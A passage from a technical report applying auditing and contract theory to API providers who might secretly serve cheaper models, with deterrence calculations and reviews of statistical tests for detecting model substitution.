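In an audit-efficient scheme, fᵢ is never more than tᵢ, so an honest agent never loses from an audit and usually gains. The principal gives this rebate, even after paying for an audit that revealed nothing new, because it can reward honest agents without rewarding liars. Suppose the principal audits a quarter of the agents who report wealth of 20.

1. At first, the agent pays 12 with or without an audit. Someone with 100 who falsely reports 20 keeps 88 three times in four and nothing otherwise, or 66 on average.
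2. The principal raises the tax to 15 and cuts the post-audit payment to 3. An honest agent still pays 12 on average, because ¾ × 15 + ¼ × 3 = 12.
3. The liar now keeps 85 three times in four, or 63.75 on average. They pay the higher tax but never receive the rebate, because an audit exposes them.
4. Since lying has become less attractive, the principal can audit less. At a rate of 22%, with a tax of about 15.4 and a post-audit payment of zero, the honest agent still pays 12 on average and the liar is back to 66.

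The principal can continue in this way until the tax takes all of the reported wealth or the post-audit payment reaches zero, so in every efficient scheme at least one of these holds for each report that the principal sometimes audits. The argument depends on audits being accurate, and Border and Sobel note that honest agents might prefer to avoid error-prone audits.

### Larger rewards and fewer audits

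Border and Sobel give an example with three levels of wealth, in which an audit costs 1. If the principal cannot pay agents, so that taxes and post-audit payments are at least zero, this scheme raises the most after audit costs:

| Wealth | How common | Tax | Audit rate | Payment after an honest report is audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 0 | no audit |

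An agent who has 2 units and reports honestly keeps both with probability 1/5 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.4 units. Reporting 1 instead would leave them with 1 unit with probability 2/5, also an average of 0.4. An agent with 3 units keeps 0.8 on average whichever report they make.

The principal raises 1.1 per agent after audit costs, compared with 1 from demanding 1 unit from everyone and never auditing. The rebate accounts for much of this gain. If audited honest agents paid the ordinary tax, the principal could raise at most about 1.04. If the principal took everything after every audit, even from honest agents, auditing would raise no more than the flat demand. Border and Sobel suggest that real brigands might be limited to this scheme, because villagers would not believe a promise to leave them anything.

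Now suppose that the principal can also pay agents. Let ε be the audit rate for reports of 2. Border and Sobel set the audit rate for reports of 1 at (1 + ε)/2, and the post-audit payment for an honest agent with 2 at

f₂ = 5/2 − 1/(2ε).

This is negative when ε is below 1/5, so the principal returns the tax and adds a reward. Taxes are 1, 2 and 2 + ε, and net revenue is 9/8 − ε/8.

| Audit rate, reports of 2 | Audit rate, reports of 1 | Reward for an audited honest agent with 2 | Net revenue |
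|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 7.5 | 1.119 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 47.5 | 1.124 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 497.5 | 1.125 |

The tax on a report of 2 has to be high enough to deter agents with 3 from making that report. But that tax takes everything from an honest agent with 2, who would rather report 1 unless the principal offers a reward for honesty. The principal pays this reward only after an audit, so rarer audits require larger rewards. Net revenue approaches 1.125 as audits become rarer but never reaches it, because the principal could not pay the reward without any audits.

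The large rewards almost eliminate audits of the middle report, but the principal still has to audit half of the lowest reports, and net revenue rises by only about 2%. Border and Sobel object that nobody would believe a promise of unlimited rewards from a principal with limited resources. They therefore rule out negative payments, although they acknowledge that zero is a somewhat arbitrary floor and that another floor would give similar results. They need limits on both what the agent can receive and what the agent can lose to guarantee that a best scheme exists.

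In *Tight Samurai Accountant*, Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) later identified a smaller set of efficient schemes that the principal can search and still find the best one.

### When agents dislike risk

Taking everything from an honest person four times in five would be a terrible policy for risk-averse people. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) studies a government that redistributes income among risk-averse taxpayers and can observe any one person's income at a cost. It shows that, in very general circumstances, the government should audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers found to have told the truth. The same analysis applies to an insurer checking its customers' claims.

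Rewards remain worthwhile because a small risk does very little harm. Suppose an honest taxpayer with logarithmic utility would otherwise keep 100, and the government audits a quarter of reports like theirs. It takes 3 more if it doesn't audit the report and gives back 9 if an audit confirms it. The taxpayer still keeps 100 on average, and the added risk is only as bad as a certain loss of 0.13. A richer person who falsely makes the same report and escapes an audit loses 3. If the government makes both amounts ten times as large, the risk becomes as bad as losing about 10, nearly eighty times as much, while the liar loses only ten times as much. The best reward for a risk-averse agent is therefore usually smaller than Border and Sobel's extreme ones.

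Using the same numbers, a buyer could replace a flat price of 100 with a payment of 97 normally and 109 after an audit confirmed that the provider had served the advertised model. If the buyer audited a quarter of the time, an honest provider would still earn 100 on average, while one that always substituted another model would never receive the 109.

Risk aversion can also make a ceiling on rewards unnecessary. According to Border and Sobel, Mookherjee and Png proved that an optimal scheme exists without one if u(c)/c approaches zero as consumption c grows, where u is the agent's utility. Square-root utility meets this condition. For an agent who starts with nothing, a one in 10,000 chance of winning 10,000 adds only 0.01 to expected utility, while a certain payment of 1 adds 1, though both cost the principal 1 on average. The principal therefore has no reason to keep increasing the prize.

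Some of Border and Sobel's other results also hold. The principal still audits reports with higher taxes less often, and never audits those who pay the highest tax. But their proof that taxes rise with wealth depends on risk neutrality, and in 1987 they did not know whether the result held for risk-averse agents with more than two possible incomes.

### Many agents and the worst equilibrium

An auditor who oversees many agents has a further problem, because whether lying is profitable for one agent can depend on what the others do, and the agents may settle into a pattern in which it is. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a principal, such as a benefits agency, that pays a large population according to what each person claims. The principal announces an audit rate for every possible claim. The agents then reach an equilibrium, in which nobody gains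 by changing only their own claim, and the principal plans for the equilibrium that is worst for it.

Write pay(k) for the payment that goes with claim k, pₖ for its audit rate and pen(k) for the penalty if the claim is false. A false claim is worth

pay(k) − pₖ · pen(k)

to whoever makes it. Since the penalty depends only on the claim, the auditor has to show that it is false but not what the truth is. That would suit hosted models, where a test might show that a provider did not serve the advertised model without identifying the model it did serve. Unlike Border and Sobel's scheme, this one does not reward audited honesty.

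In the paper's example, half of the agents are entitled to 1 and half to 2. A false claim to 2 carries a penalty of 4, and an audit costs 1. If p is the audit rate, an agent entitled to 1 gets 1 by being honest and an average of 2 − 4p by lying, so an audit rate above 25% deters lying. At exactly 25% these agents are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie. The principal's payoff is then 0.25 per agent, compared with almost 1.875 at a rate slightly above 25%. No audit rate is optimal, since any rate above 25% could be a little lower. This matters much less than the lack of an optimum in Becker's argument, because the principal can audit 26% of claims to 2 and lose almost nothing.

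Das and colleagues also prove that raising penalties never hurts the principal, even in the worst equilibrium. If a penalty rises from pen(k) to pen′(k), the principal can reduce the audit rate to

p′ₖ = pₖ · pen(k)/pen′(k).

If the principal raises the penalty and lowers the audit rate in proportion, the expected penalty for each false claim stays the same. The agents therefore have the same equilibria, and the principal spends less on audits. In the example, doubling the penalty to 8 lowers the critical audit rate to 12.5%, and a penalty of 40 lowers it to 2.5%. As in Becker's argument, the principal would always want the highest penalty the law allows.

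Higher penalties help even more when the auditor can do only a limited number of audits. Suppose there are 1,000 agents in the example and the auditor can check 200 claims. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim 2, and the auditor can check 40% of them, which is enough to keep them honest. If everyone claims 2, the auditor can check only 20%, which is too few to deter lying. So with 200 audits, either situation can persist. With a penalty of 4, the auditor must be able to check more than 250 claims to rule out the one where everyone claims 2. Doubling the penalty reduces this to 125, so 200 audits would be enough.

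## The audit rate and penalty that would deter a provider

The main mismatch between Townsend's theory and hosted models is that a provider chooses which model it serves, and returns the same model name and bill whether or not it cheats. A lender can audit the borrowers who report low incomes, but a buyer receives no equivalent report that would show which providers to audit.

This is therefore a problem of hidden action with inspection. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) studies an agent who secretly decides whether to follow costly safety rules, and a principal who can pay for a random inspection that reveals the agent's choice. The same setup describes an API quite well if "following safety rules" is replaced with "running the advertised model".

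Most of the other terms in Townsend's model have a counterpart.

| Townsend's loan | Hosted model |
|---|---|
| Borrower | Provider |
| Lender | Buyer, or an auditor working for the buyer |
| Income, which luck determines | Model that answered the request, which the provider chooses |
| Reported income | Model name in the reply, and the bill |
| Verification | Audit of a request |
| Payment without verification | Advertised price |
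| What a caught liar loses | Refund plus any fine |

Since the provider's report never varies, the auditor has to pick requests at random or use another trigger. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the buyer sees a free but crude signal before deciding whether to pay for a closer inspection. The inspection measures the quality of the answer and does not identify the model. In one experiment, the provider could answer with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o, and the free signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters. GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, although it cost less. Under the best contract, the buyer inspected only short answers and paid $0.47 for those that compared well with a reference answer from GPT-4. The buyer paid $0.03 for long answers without inspecting them. The buyer was 14%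 better off than under the best contract that did not adapt to the signal.

Unlike random selection, a signal like this probably works only while the provider ignores it. A provider that knew the rule could instruct the cheaper model to write shorter answers.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose that audits are exact, so that checking a request shows with certainty whether the advertised model answered it. Let s be the provider's saving from substituting on one request, p the audit rate and F the penalty for each detected request, including any refund. A provider that substitutes earns s more than an honest one but loses F with probability p. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

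p × F ≥ s.

The price does not appear in the condition because the provider collects it either way. Townsend's two-income example, with its gain of 40 and loss of 80, follows the same rule. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) applies the condition to providers who post a deposit and lose part of it when caught.

Suppose a request costs the buyer $0.003, roughly the price of 300 output tokens at $10 per million. Running the advertised model costs the provider $0.0025, and running the substitute costs $0.0005, so substitution saves $0.002 per request. The table shows the smallest penalty that removes the gain from cheating at each audit rate. The last column is based on a cost of one cent per audit.

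| Audit rate | Penalty per detected request | Penalty as a multiple of the price | Audit cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | $0.003 | 1 | $0.0067 |
| 1 in 10 | $0.02 | 7 | $0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | $0.20 | 67 | $0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 | 667 | $0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 | 6,667 | $0.000001 |

At an audit rate of 1 in 10,000, the penalty has to be $20 per detected request. This is trivial for a large company but thousands of times the value of the request. If the buyer can get back only the $0.003 it paid, the auditor has to check two thirds of all requests, and the audits cost more than twice as much as the answers.

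A buyer usually doesn't know the provider's costs, so can't calculate the saving s. Shang and colleagues estimate it from the difference in API prices between the promised model and a cheaper version, which gives 15 to 40% of the fee. This is a rough proxy, since prices include profit. A more cautious buyer could use the full price in place of s, because the saving cannot exceed the price as long as the price covers the cost of running the advertised model. In the example, this raises the penalty from $20 to $30, which seems a small increase for not needing to know the provider's finances.

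### Substituting on only some requests

A provider might hope to escape notice by substituting on only a few requests. If it handles N requests and substitutes on a share q of them, its average gain is

q × N × (s − p × F).

The share q of requests on which a provider substitutes does not affect whether cheating pays, because the saving and the expected penalty are both proportional to q. Over a million requests, a provider that always substitutes saves $2,000. At an audit rate of 1 in 10,000, it can expect 100 detections, which cost $2,000 at $20 each. If it substitutes on one request in a hundred, it saves $20 and can expect one detection, which costs $20.

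Deterring a provider from cheating is different from detecting that it cheats. The number of audits needed to catch a provider depends on how often it cheats and how confident the auditor wants to be, but not on total traffic (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *IMMACULATE*). If a provider substitutes on 10% of requests, 29 exact audits have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. In Guo and colleagues' example, the test flags only 1% of dishonest responses, so the auditor needs about 3,000 audits.

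These numbers are the same for a service with a million requests a day and one with a billion. But if the number of audits stays fixed, the penalty needed to deter a provider grows in proportion to the traffic. With 29 audits spread over a billion requests, it would have to be about $69,000 per detected request.

The condition also assumes that the provider pays a penalty for every detected request. If it pays only once, the timing of the audits matters. Suppose a buyer sends a million requests a month and checks 100 of them at the end of the month. A provider that always substitutes will certainly be caught, but by then it has saved $2,000, so a single penalty has to be at least that large. If the buyer instead audits requests as they arrive and stops buying after the first detection, the provider gets through about 10,000 requests on average and saves only $20.

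### Substitution is not the only way to save

An audit that identifies the model would not detect a provider cutting reasoning effort, which saves money without changing the weights. Fallah and Jordan's inspections likewise show whether the agent followed the safety rules, but not how much effort it put into the rest of the job.

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) describe a contract in which the buyer pays for results. The provider secretly chooses a model and a token budget, and receives a share of the answer's value. In their analysis, accuracy rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off. As its share rises, the provider uses more tokens, and it typically switches from the cheap model to the more capable one once the share reaches a threshold. If no allowed share reaches that threshold, the provider always uses the cheap model. The buyer doesn't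 need to know which model ran, but must be able to measure accuracy.

Paying for results can also fail when the buyer is free to leave. Velasevic and colleagues consider a buyer who pays for each success and stops after the first one. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lowest expected cost of reaching a success. On the benchmark figures for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet's expected cost is only about 36% of Opus's, although Sonnet fails more often. The provider would therefore use Sonnet however much the buyer paid per success. Audits with a penalty for each detected substitution avoid this problem because the deterrence condition applies to each request separately. They deter the provider whenever the buyer stops, provided that the penalty can still be imposed afterwards.

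### When the buyer can only withhold payment

Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024), in *Contracts with Inspections*, study a principal who commits in advance to a payment and a probability of inspection. If an inspection shows that the agent did not take the agreed action, the principal can withhold payment but cannot impose a fine. Ezra and colleagues prove that the principal gains nothing by inspecting other actions in addition to the agreed one. As in Das and colleagues' model, then, an API's auditor would not need to identify what the provider served instead.

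If the penalty m equals the price, the deterrence condition becomes p × m ≥ s, so the audit rate p must be at least the saving s divided by the price. The auditor would have to check 15 to 40% of requests, based on Shang and colleagues' estimate of the saving. Even if an audit costs no more than running the advertised model again ($0.0025 in the example), checking two thirds of requests raises the buyer's bill by more than half.

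The buyer can also offer a higher price, which gives the provider more to lose. If a is the cost of an audit, the buyer's total cost per request is

m + a × s/m,

which is lowest when m is the square root of a × s, as long as that price covers the provider's costs. With one-cent audits, the best price in the example is about $0.0045, and the auditor checks 45% of requests. The buyer's total cost falls from about $0.0097 to $0.0089 per request, which is still about three times the original price. Fallah and Jordan find the same pattern in their more general model. When inspections become more expensive, the principal inspects less and pays the agent more.

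Refusing to pay for bad answers could provide some deterrence without audits. If one substituted answer in ten is so poor that the buyer notices and refuses to pay, the required audit rate in the example falls from 67% to 63%. This small gain relies on the assumption in Fallah and Jordan's model that an honest agent never causes the bad outcome. That assumption fits poorly here because the advertised model sometimes gives terrible answers too, so refusing to pay for them would also hurt honest providers.

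The buyer could avoid both fines and frequent audits by offering the very large rewards that Border and Sobel ruled out. Suppose the buyer pays nothing for unaudited requests and $30 for each request that an audit confirms as genuine. At an audit rate of 1 in 10,000, an honest provider still earns $0.003 per request on average, and one that always substitutes earns nothing. Ezra and colleagues rule out this kind of contract because it relies on an agent accepting an arbitrarily small chance of being paid. Saig and colleagues prove that here too, there is no best contract whenever costly inspections are useful. A best contract does exist if the payment after an inspection can never exceed the payment without one, or if the buyer cannot commit to a probability of inspection.

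The objection about tiny probabilities seems weaker for a large API than for a single job. With a million requests a month, the provider can expect 100 audits, give or take about 10, so its monthly revenue would usually fall between $2,700 and $3,300. If its costs were $2,500, it would lose money about one month in twenty. The larger problem is that every audit would now cost the buyer $30, so a buyer who runs the draw would be tempted to skip audits.

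### A contract with two prices

Townsend's model fits better if the provider has something to report. The following contract is original to this report.

Suppose the provider sometimes runs short of capacity, and only the provider knows when. For each request, it either claims to have used the full model and charges a high price H, or reports using a named fallback model and charges a low price L. The auditor checks a random share p of the full-model claims and none of the fallback reports. The provider pays a penalty F for each false claim that an audit detects.

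Capacity now plays the part of the borrower's income. The provider doesn't choose it, but learns it privately and then makes a report that affects the payment. A false claim to have used the full model earns the provider an extra H − L, so the deterrence condition becomes

p × F ≥ H − L.

The penalty has to cover the gap between the two prices, not the saving in running costs. The prices also have to give the provider a reason to use the advertised model when capacity is ample and the fallback when it is short. The gap must therefore be at least what the fallback saves when capacity is ample, or the provider would always use the fallback and say so, and no more than what it saves when capacity is short, or the provider would have no reason to switch.

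In the example, serving the fallback instead of the full model saves the provider $0.002 per request when capacity is ample. When capacity is short, suppose that running the full model costs the provider $0.006 because it has to turn away more profitable work, which raises the saving to $0.0055. Prices of $0.003 for the full model and $0.0008 for the fallback leave a gap of $0.0022, which lies between the two savings. At an audit rate of 1 in 10,000, the penalty has to be $22. The provider's average profit per request is then as follows.

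| What the provider does | Capacity ample | Capacity short |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the full model and says so | $0.0005 | −$0.0030 |
| Uses the fallback and says so | $0.0003 | $0.0003 |
| Uses the fallback but claims the full model | $0.0003 | $0.0003 |

In both cases, a penalty slightly above $22 makes lying about the fallback worse for the provider than admitting to it. The provider uses the full model when it can and admits to the fallback when it can't.

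With a single price, a $20 penalty would deter substitution when capacity was ample. When capacity was short, the penalty would have to be $55 if the provider had to answer every request, or $25 if it could refuse requests without charge. With two prices, a smaller penalty is enough because an honest provider still earns something during a shortage. The buyer also gets a lower-priced answer instead of an error.

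A refund works poorly with this contract. If a caught provider pays back only the difference between the two prices, it ends up with what it would have earned by telling the truth, so the auditor would have to check every claim to have used the full model. If the provider pays back the whole $0.003, the auditor has to check 73% of those claims.

The contract still does not fit Townsend's model exactly, because the provider chooses which model to serve even after learning its capacity. The audit checks which model answered, not whether capacity was really short. Leaving fallback claims unaudited is safe only if the provider has no third, still cheaper model that it could pass off as the fallback.

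### Fallbacks that providers already disclose

Some APIs already charge different prices for two tiers of service and declare which tier handled a request, though the tiers differ mostly in speed. Google's *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* introduces a premium tier that gives requests priority when the service is busy. If congestion causes a customer to exceed this tier's limits, Google handles the overflow at the standard tier, charges the standard rate and names the tier in the reply's header. Microsoft likewise moves some priority requests to standard processing at peak times, bills them at standard rates and labels the replies as standard.

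OpenAI may downgrade some requests for Fast mode, its faster service, in rare cases when the service is performing badly and the customer's traffic is rising too quickly. The customer can see their own traffic but can't directly see how the service is performing, so part of the trigger is private information, as in the two-price contract. The customer pays the standard rate for a downgraded request, and OpenAI marks the reply with the service tier "default", which here means standard speed.

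These arrangements change the speed but not the advertised model. Customers can roughly check the speed for free by timing the replies, but they would have no such obvious clue if they received a different model.

A buyer who uses OpenRouter can also list fallback models to try if the first one returns an error, including when it is down or rate-limited. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the buyer pays the price of the model that finally answered, which is named in the reply. This is close to the two-price contract, with a marketplace between the buyer and the provider.

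A safety refusal triggers Anthropic's opt-in fallback from Claude Fable 5 to another model. The buyer names that model in the request, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows with Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic charges for the fallback answer at that model's rates.

In all of these cases, the provider's own software produces the label, and the provider gives up the higher price by being honest. The two-price contract would add random checks of replies that carry the more expensive label, and a penalty for false labels. The lower price alone gives providers no reason to label replies honestly, though they may well do so already out of concern for their reputation or because the law requires it.

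### Four premises

The single-price and two-price contracts depend on the same four assumptions. Guo and colleagues explicitly make two of them, that the auditor is always honest and that the provider cannot tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could violate the second assumption by recognizing repeated prompts or known benchmark questions and using the advertised model only for those. Shang and colleagues assume perfect audits and an honest verifier in their basic model.

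The figures in the table continue the example, with an audit rate of 1 in 10,000 unless the table gives another.

| Premise | What both contracts assume | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | An audit shows with certainty whether the advertised model answered the request. | If audits miss half of substituted requests, the penalty has to double, to $40 with one price or $44 with two. If audits also give false alarms, honest providers pay penalties. |
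| Audits that do not change which model the provider uses | The provider cannot tell which requests the auditor will check. | The provider uses the advertised model for audited requests and the substitute for the rest, so no penalty deters it. |
| Collectable penalties | The provider really loses the full penalty for every detected request. | If it can lose at most $1, the auditor has to check 1 request in 500 with one price, or 1 full-model claim in 455 with two. |
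| A committed auditor | The auditor keeps checking at the announced rate, even when every audit finds an honest provider. | If the provider expects no audits, it gains $0.002 from each substituted request with one price, or $0.0022 from each false claim with two. |

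## What tests from outside the provider can detect

Real audits are less exact than the deterrence condition assumes. If the model's weights are open, an auditor can compare the provider's answers with those of a reference model, but both sets are partly random, so the comparison can show only that they probably came from different sources. The result also applies to a batch of answers, not to a single request. The quality of such a test depends on its power, the probability that it flags a provider who substitutes another model, and its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags an honest provider.

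### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the audit as a standard two-sample test. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the API and the reference model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Let k be that count, let a and a′ be two reference answers to a prompt, and let b and b′ be two API answers to it. The test estimates

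E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)].

Suppose that two answers from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average. If the API runs the reference model, an API answer and a reference answer also match at 20 positions on average, and the result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match at only 14, the result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. To see how large a result chance could produce, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the result each time. Flagging the API only when the real result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%.

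In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The median power (the probability of detecting a change) was 77.4% against a range of altered models, including quantized copies and copies with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a provider's text). When they substituted a different model, power was 100% for every pair they tried except pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

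"Model Equality Testing" (Gao et al., 2024) audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies sold four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. The test flagged 11 endpoints, when one or two would be expected by chance. A flag does not show that the provider cheated. Some endpoints' outputs were further from those of Meta's weights than a completely different model's would have been, but a fault in the serving software could cause that as easily as a swapped model.

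### Small changes and small shares

Cai and colleagues got much worse results from the same test. Even when the substitute answered every request, the test's power for smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the rate at which it flags honest providers. Its power was higher for larger models, but fell to about 5% when the provider substituted on only 20% of requests.

Other methods were also poor at detecting quantized copies. A classifier trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B answered 78.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy answered 77.8%. Cai and colleagues also set both the API and the local model to choose the most probable token every time, which in theory produces identical text.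 Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and serving software.

The paper's first version called log-probabilities the strongest signal available to software, able to reveal even quantization, though not accurate enough to rely on. The later version concludes that ordinary variation in production systems prevents them from working as a test. The later view seems safer for live APIs, because commercial servers process many customers' requests together, which can slightly change the log-probabilities even when the weights are the same.

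### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor also draws 100 answers to that prompt from the reference model and scores every answer, including the API's, by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its words tend to fall. The auditor then ranks the API's answer among the other 100 by score. If the API runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over 100 prompts. If the API runs a substitute, the ranks tend to bunch together, and a standard statistical test measures the unevenness.

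Zhu and colleagues reported the test's power averaged over all substitution rates from 0% to 100%. A test that flagged providers at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Advertised model | Rank test, 4-bit copy | Equality test, 4-bit copy | Rank test, 8-bit copy | Equality test, 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
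| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Both tests could therefore barely detect an 8-bit copy. This is less serious than missing a 4-bit copy, because a contract that names only the model probably allows 8-bit weights.

On live APIs, the rank test flagged Llama-3.2-3B at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, in more than 95% of trials. For Mistral-7B at Hugging Face, the equality test flagged the endpoint every time, while the rank test flagged it only 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that the API was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the text and invalidated the position-by-position comparison. After they restored the space, the equality test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time. An auditor who had not investigated the first result would have wrongly accused the host of fraud.

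### Testing against every honest configuration

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the test may reject. In the simplest equality test, the null hypothesis is that the API behaves exactly like one particular copy of the model. An honest provider can fail that test by choosing a different temperature. A composite null hypothesis is instead that the API uses any one of the configurations in C, the agreed set of acceptable configurations. The auditor flags a provider only if none of them could plausibly explain its answers. This protects honest providers but makes cheating harder to detect, because a cheating provider can pass if its answers are plausible under even one configuration in C, however unusual.

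Honest providers can configure the same model in many ways. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied a marketplace that listed 29 providers of open-weight models in late 2025. Hosts of nominally the same model differed in the maximum input length they accepted, how they reported errors and which API features they supported. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) also found differences in quality, which drifted over time. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag honest providers when the model works as an agent. Its own test instead compares which tools the model chooses to call, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models on which it was tried.

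*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, builds the composite null hypothesis into a test of the text alone.

1. The auditor sends about 200 ordinary prompts to the API and gets one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs the advertised model over each answer to see how surprising it finds the tokens. Let sₜ be the surprise at token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ the surprise that the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² the variance. The answer's score is z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).
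3. The auditor finds the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes any shift that affects all the answers alike, such as a provider's choice of a higher temperature.
4. The auditor counts the answers whose score is still above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many.

To set a limit on how many answers can score above 3, TokenRhythm generated answers from the real model in 16 to 19 honest configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and precisions. For each configuration, it found the count that an honest batch would exceed no more than 5% of the time, and it used the highest of these counts as the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 answers in 200. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, an honest batch would contain an answer above 3 only about a quarter of the time, so most of the allowance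 is for departures from that curve in honest batches.

TokenRhythm tried the test on 26 real endpoints that it had classed as plainly honest. The test flagged each of them in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. If C had not included penalties, the test would have flagged one developer's own endpoint, which applies a presence penalty, in 27% of audits with short answers. C was still too narrow to cover a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged that provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

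The next table gives the test's power, in percent, with 200 requests. Short answers have at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400. The advertised model is Qwen3.8-27B in the first four rows and Gemma-4-31B in the last.

| Substitute | Short, 5% substituted | Short, 10% | Short, 25% | Long, 5% | Long, 10% | Long, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an independent host | 9 | 33 | 73 | 19 | 69 | 98 |
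| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 11 | 42 | 78 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23 | 73 | 98 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29 | 89 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |

A low substitution rate is hard to detect because a batch contains few substituted answers, about ten in 200 at a rate of 5%. With a threshold of 7, at least eight answers have to look strange, so nearly all of the substituted ones must do so. At a 10% rate, sending 400 requests instead of 200 raises the power for the first substitute in the table from 33% to 62% with short answers and from 69% to 93% with long ones.

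When the answers were long, the audit caught Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform at most 7% of the time at every budget and substitution rate that TokenRhythm tried. The same model from an independent host was easy to catch, so detection depends on how a provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. The low detection rate is less worrying because Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the advertised model and has the same number of weights, so serving it would probably save the provider very little. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is much cheaper to run because it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, and the audit usually caught it at a substitution rate of 10%.

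Quantization is a larger gap in what the test detects. The test counts 4-bit weights among the honest configurations, so it isn't meant to flag them. Three Qwen endpoints advertise 4-bit weights, and the test flagged them in at most 0.3% of audits. A buyer who considers a 4-bit copy a breach would need a different test.

One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges, plus two to eight minutes on a GPU. Excluding GPU time, that is under a tenth of a cent per request, while the deterrence examples assume one cent. But nobody has yet measured the test's power on a provider known to cheat. TokenRhythm simulated cheating providers by mixing real answers from the substitute model with answers it generated from the advertised model.

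When TokenRhythm set the thresholds of the equality test and the rank test in the same cautious way, neither detected a 10% substitution rate with 200 short answers. TokenRhythm adapted both tests itself, so their designers might get better results. The result still suggests that much of the power reported for earlier tests depended on knowing exactly how an honest provider would run the model.

Some newer tests are designed to estimate the substitution rate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a small change of temperature produced an estimated substitution rate of 4%, and that its test flagged such a change only 8% of the time. When a different model answered every request, the estimate was 53%, so the method separates cheating from honest retuning quite well but underestimated the true rate by about half. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates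 the rate, but it counts a false alarm only when the honest provider uses the reference configuration, so its false-alarm rate leaves out most of the honest variation that *API-TAIL* is designed to cover.

### How common substitution is

The evidence differs sharply between companies that host open-weight models and those that resell access to closed ones. TokenRhythm provides weak but useful evidence about the hosts. It measured false alarms by assuming that its 26 endpoints served the advertised models, but the test would have flagged them far more often if many had been using cheap substitutes at high rates.

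Resellers look much worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs" that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. These are unofficial services that sell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developer does not. In late 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular shadow APIs with LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model.

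To check their tools, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutes, while the equality test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At LLMmap's false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should have failed by chance.

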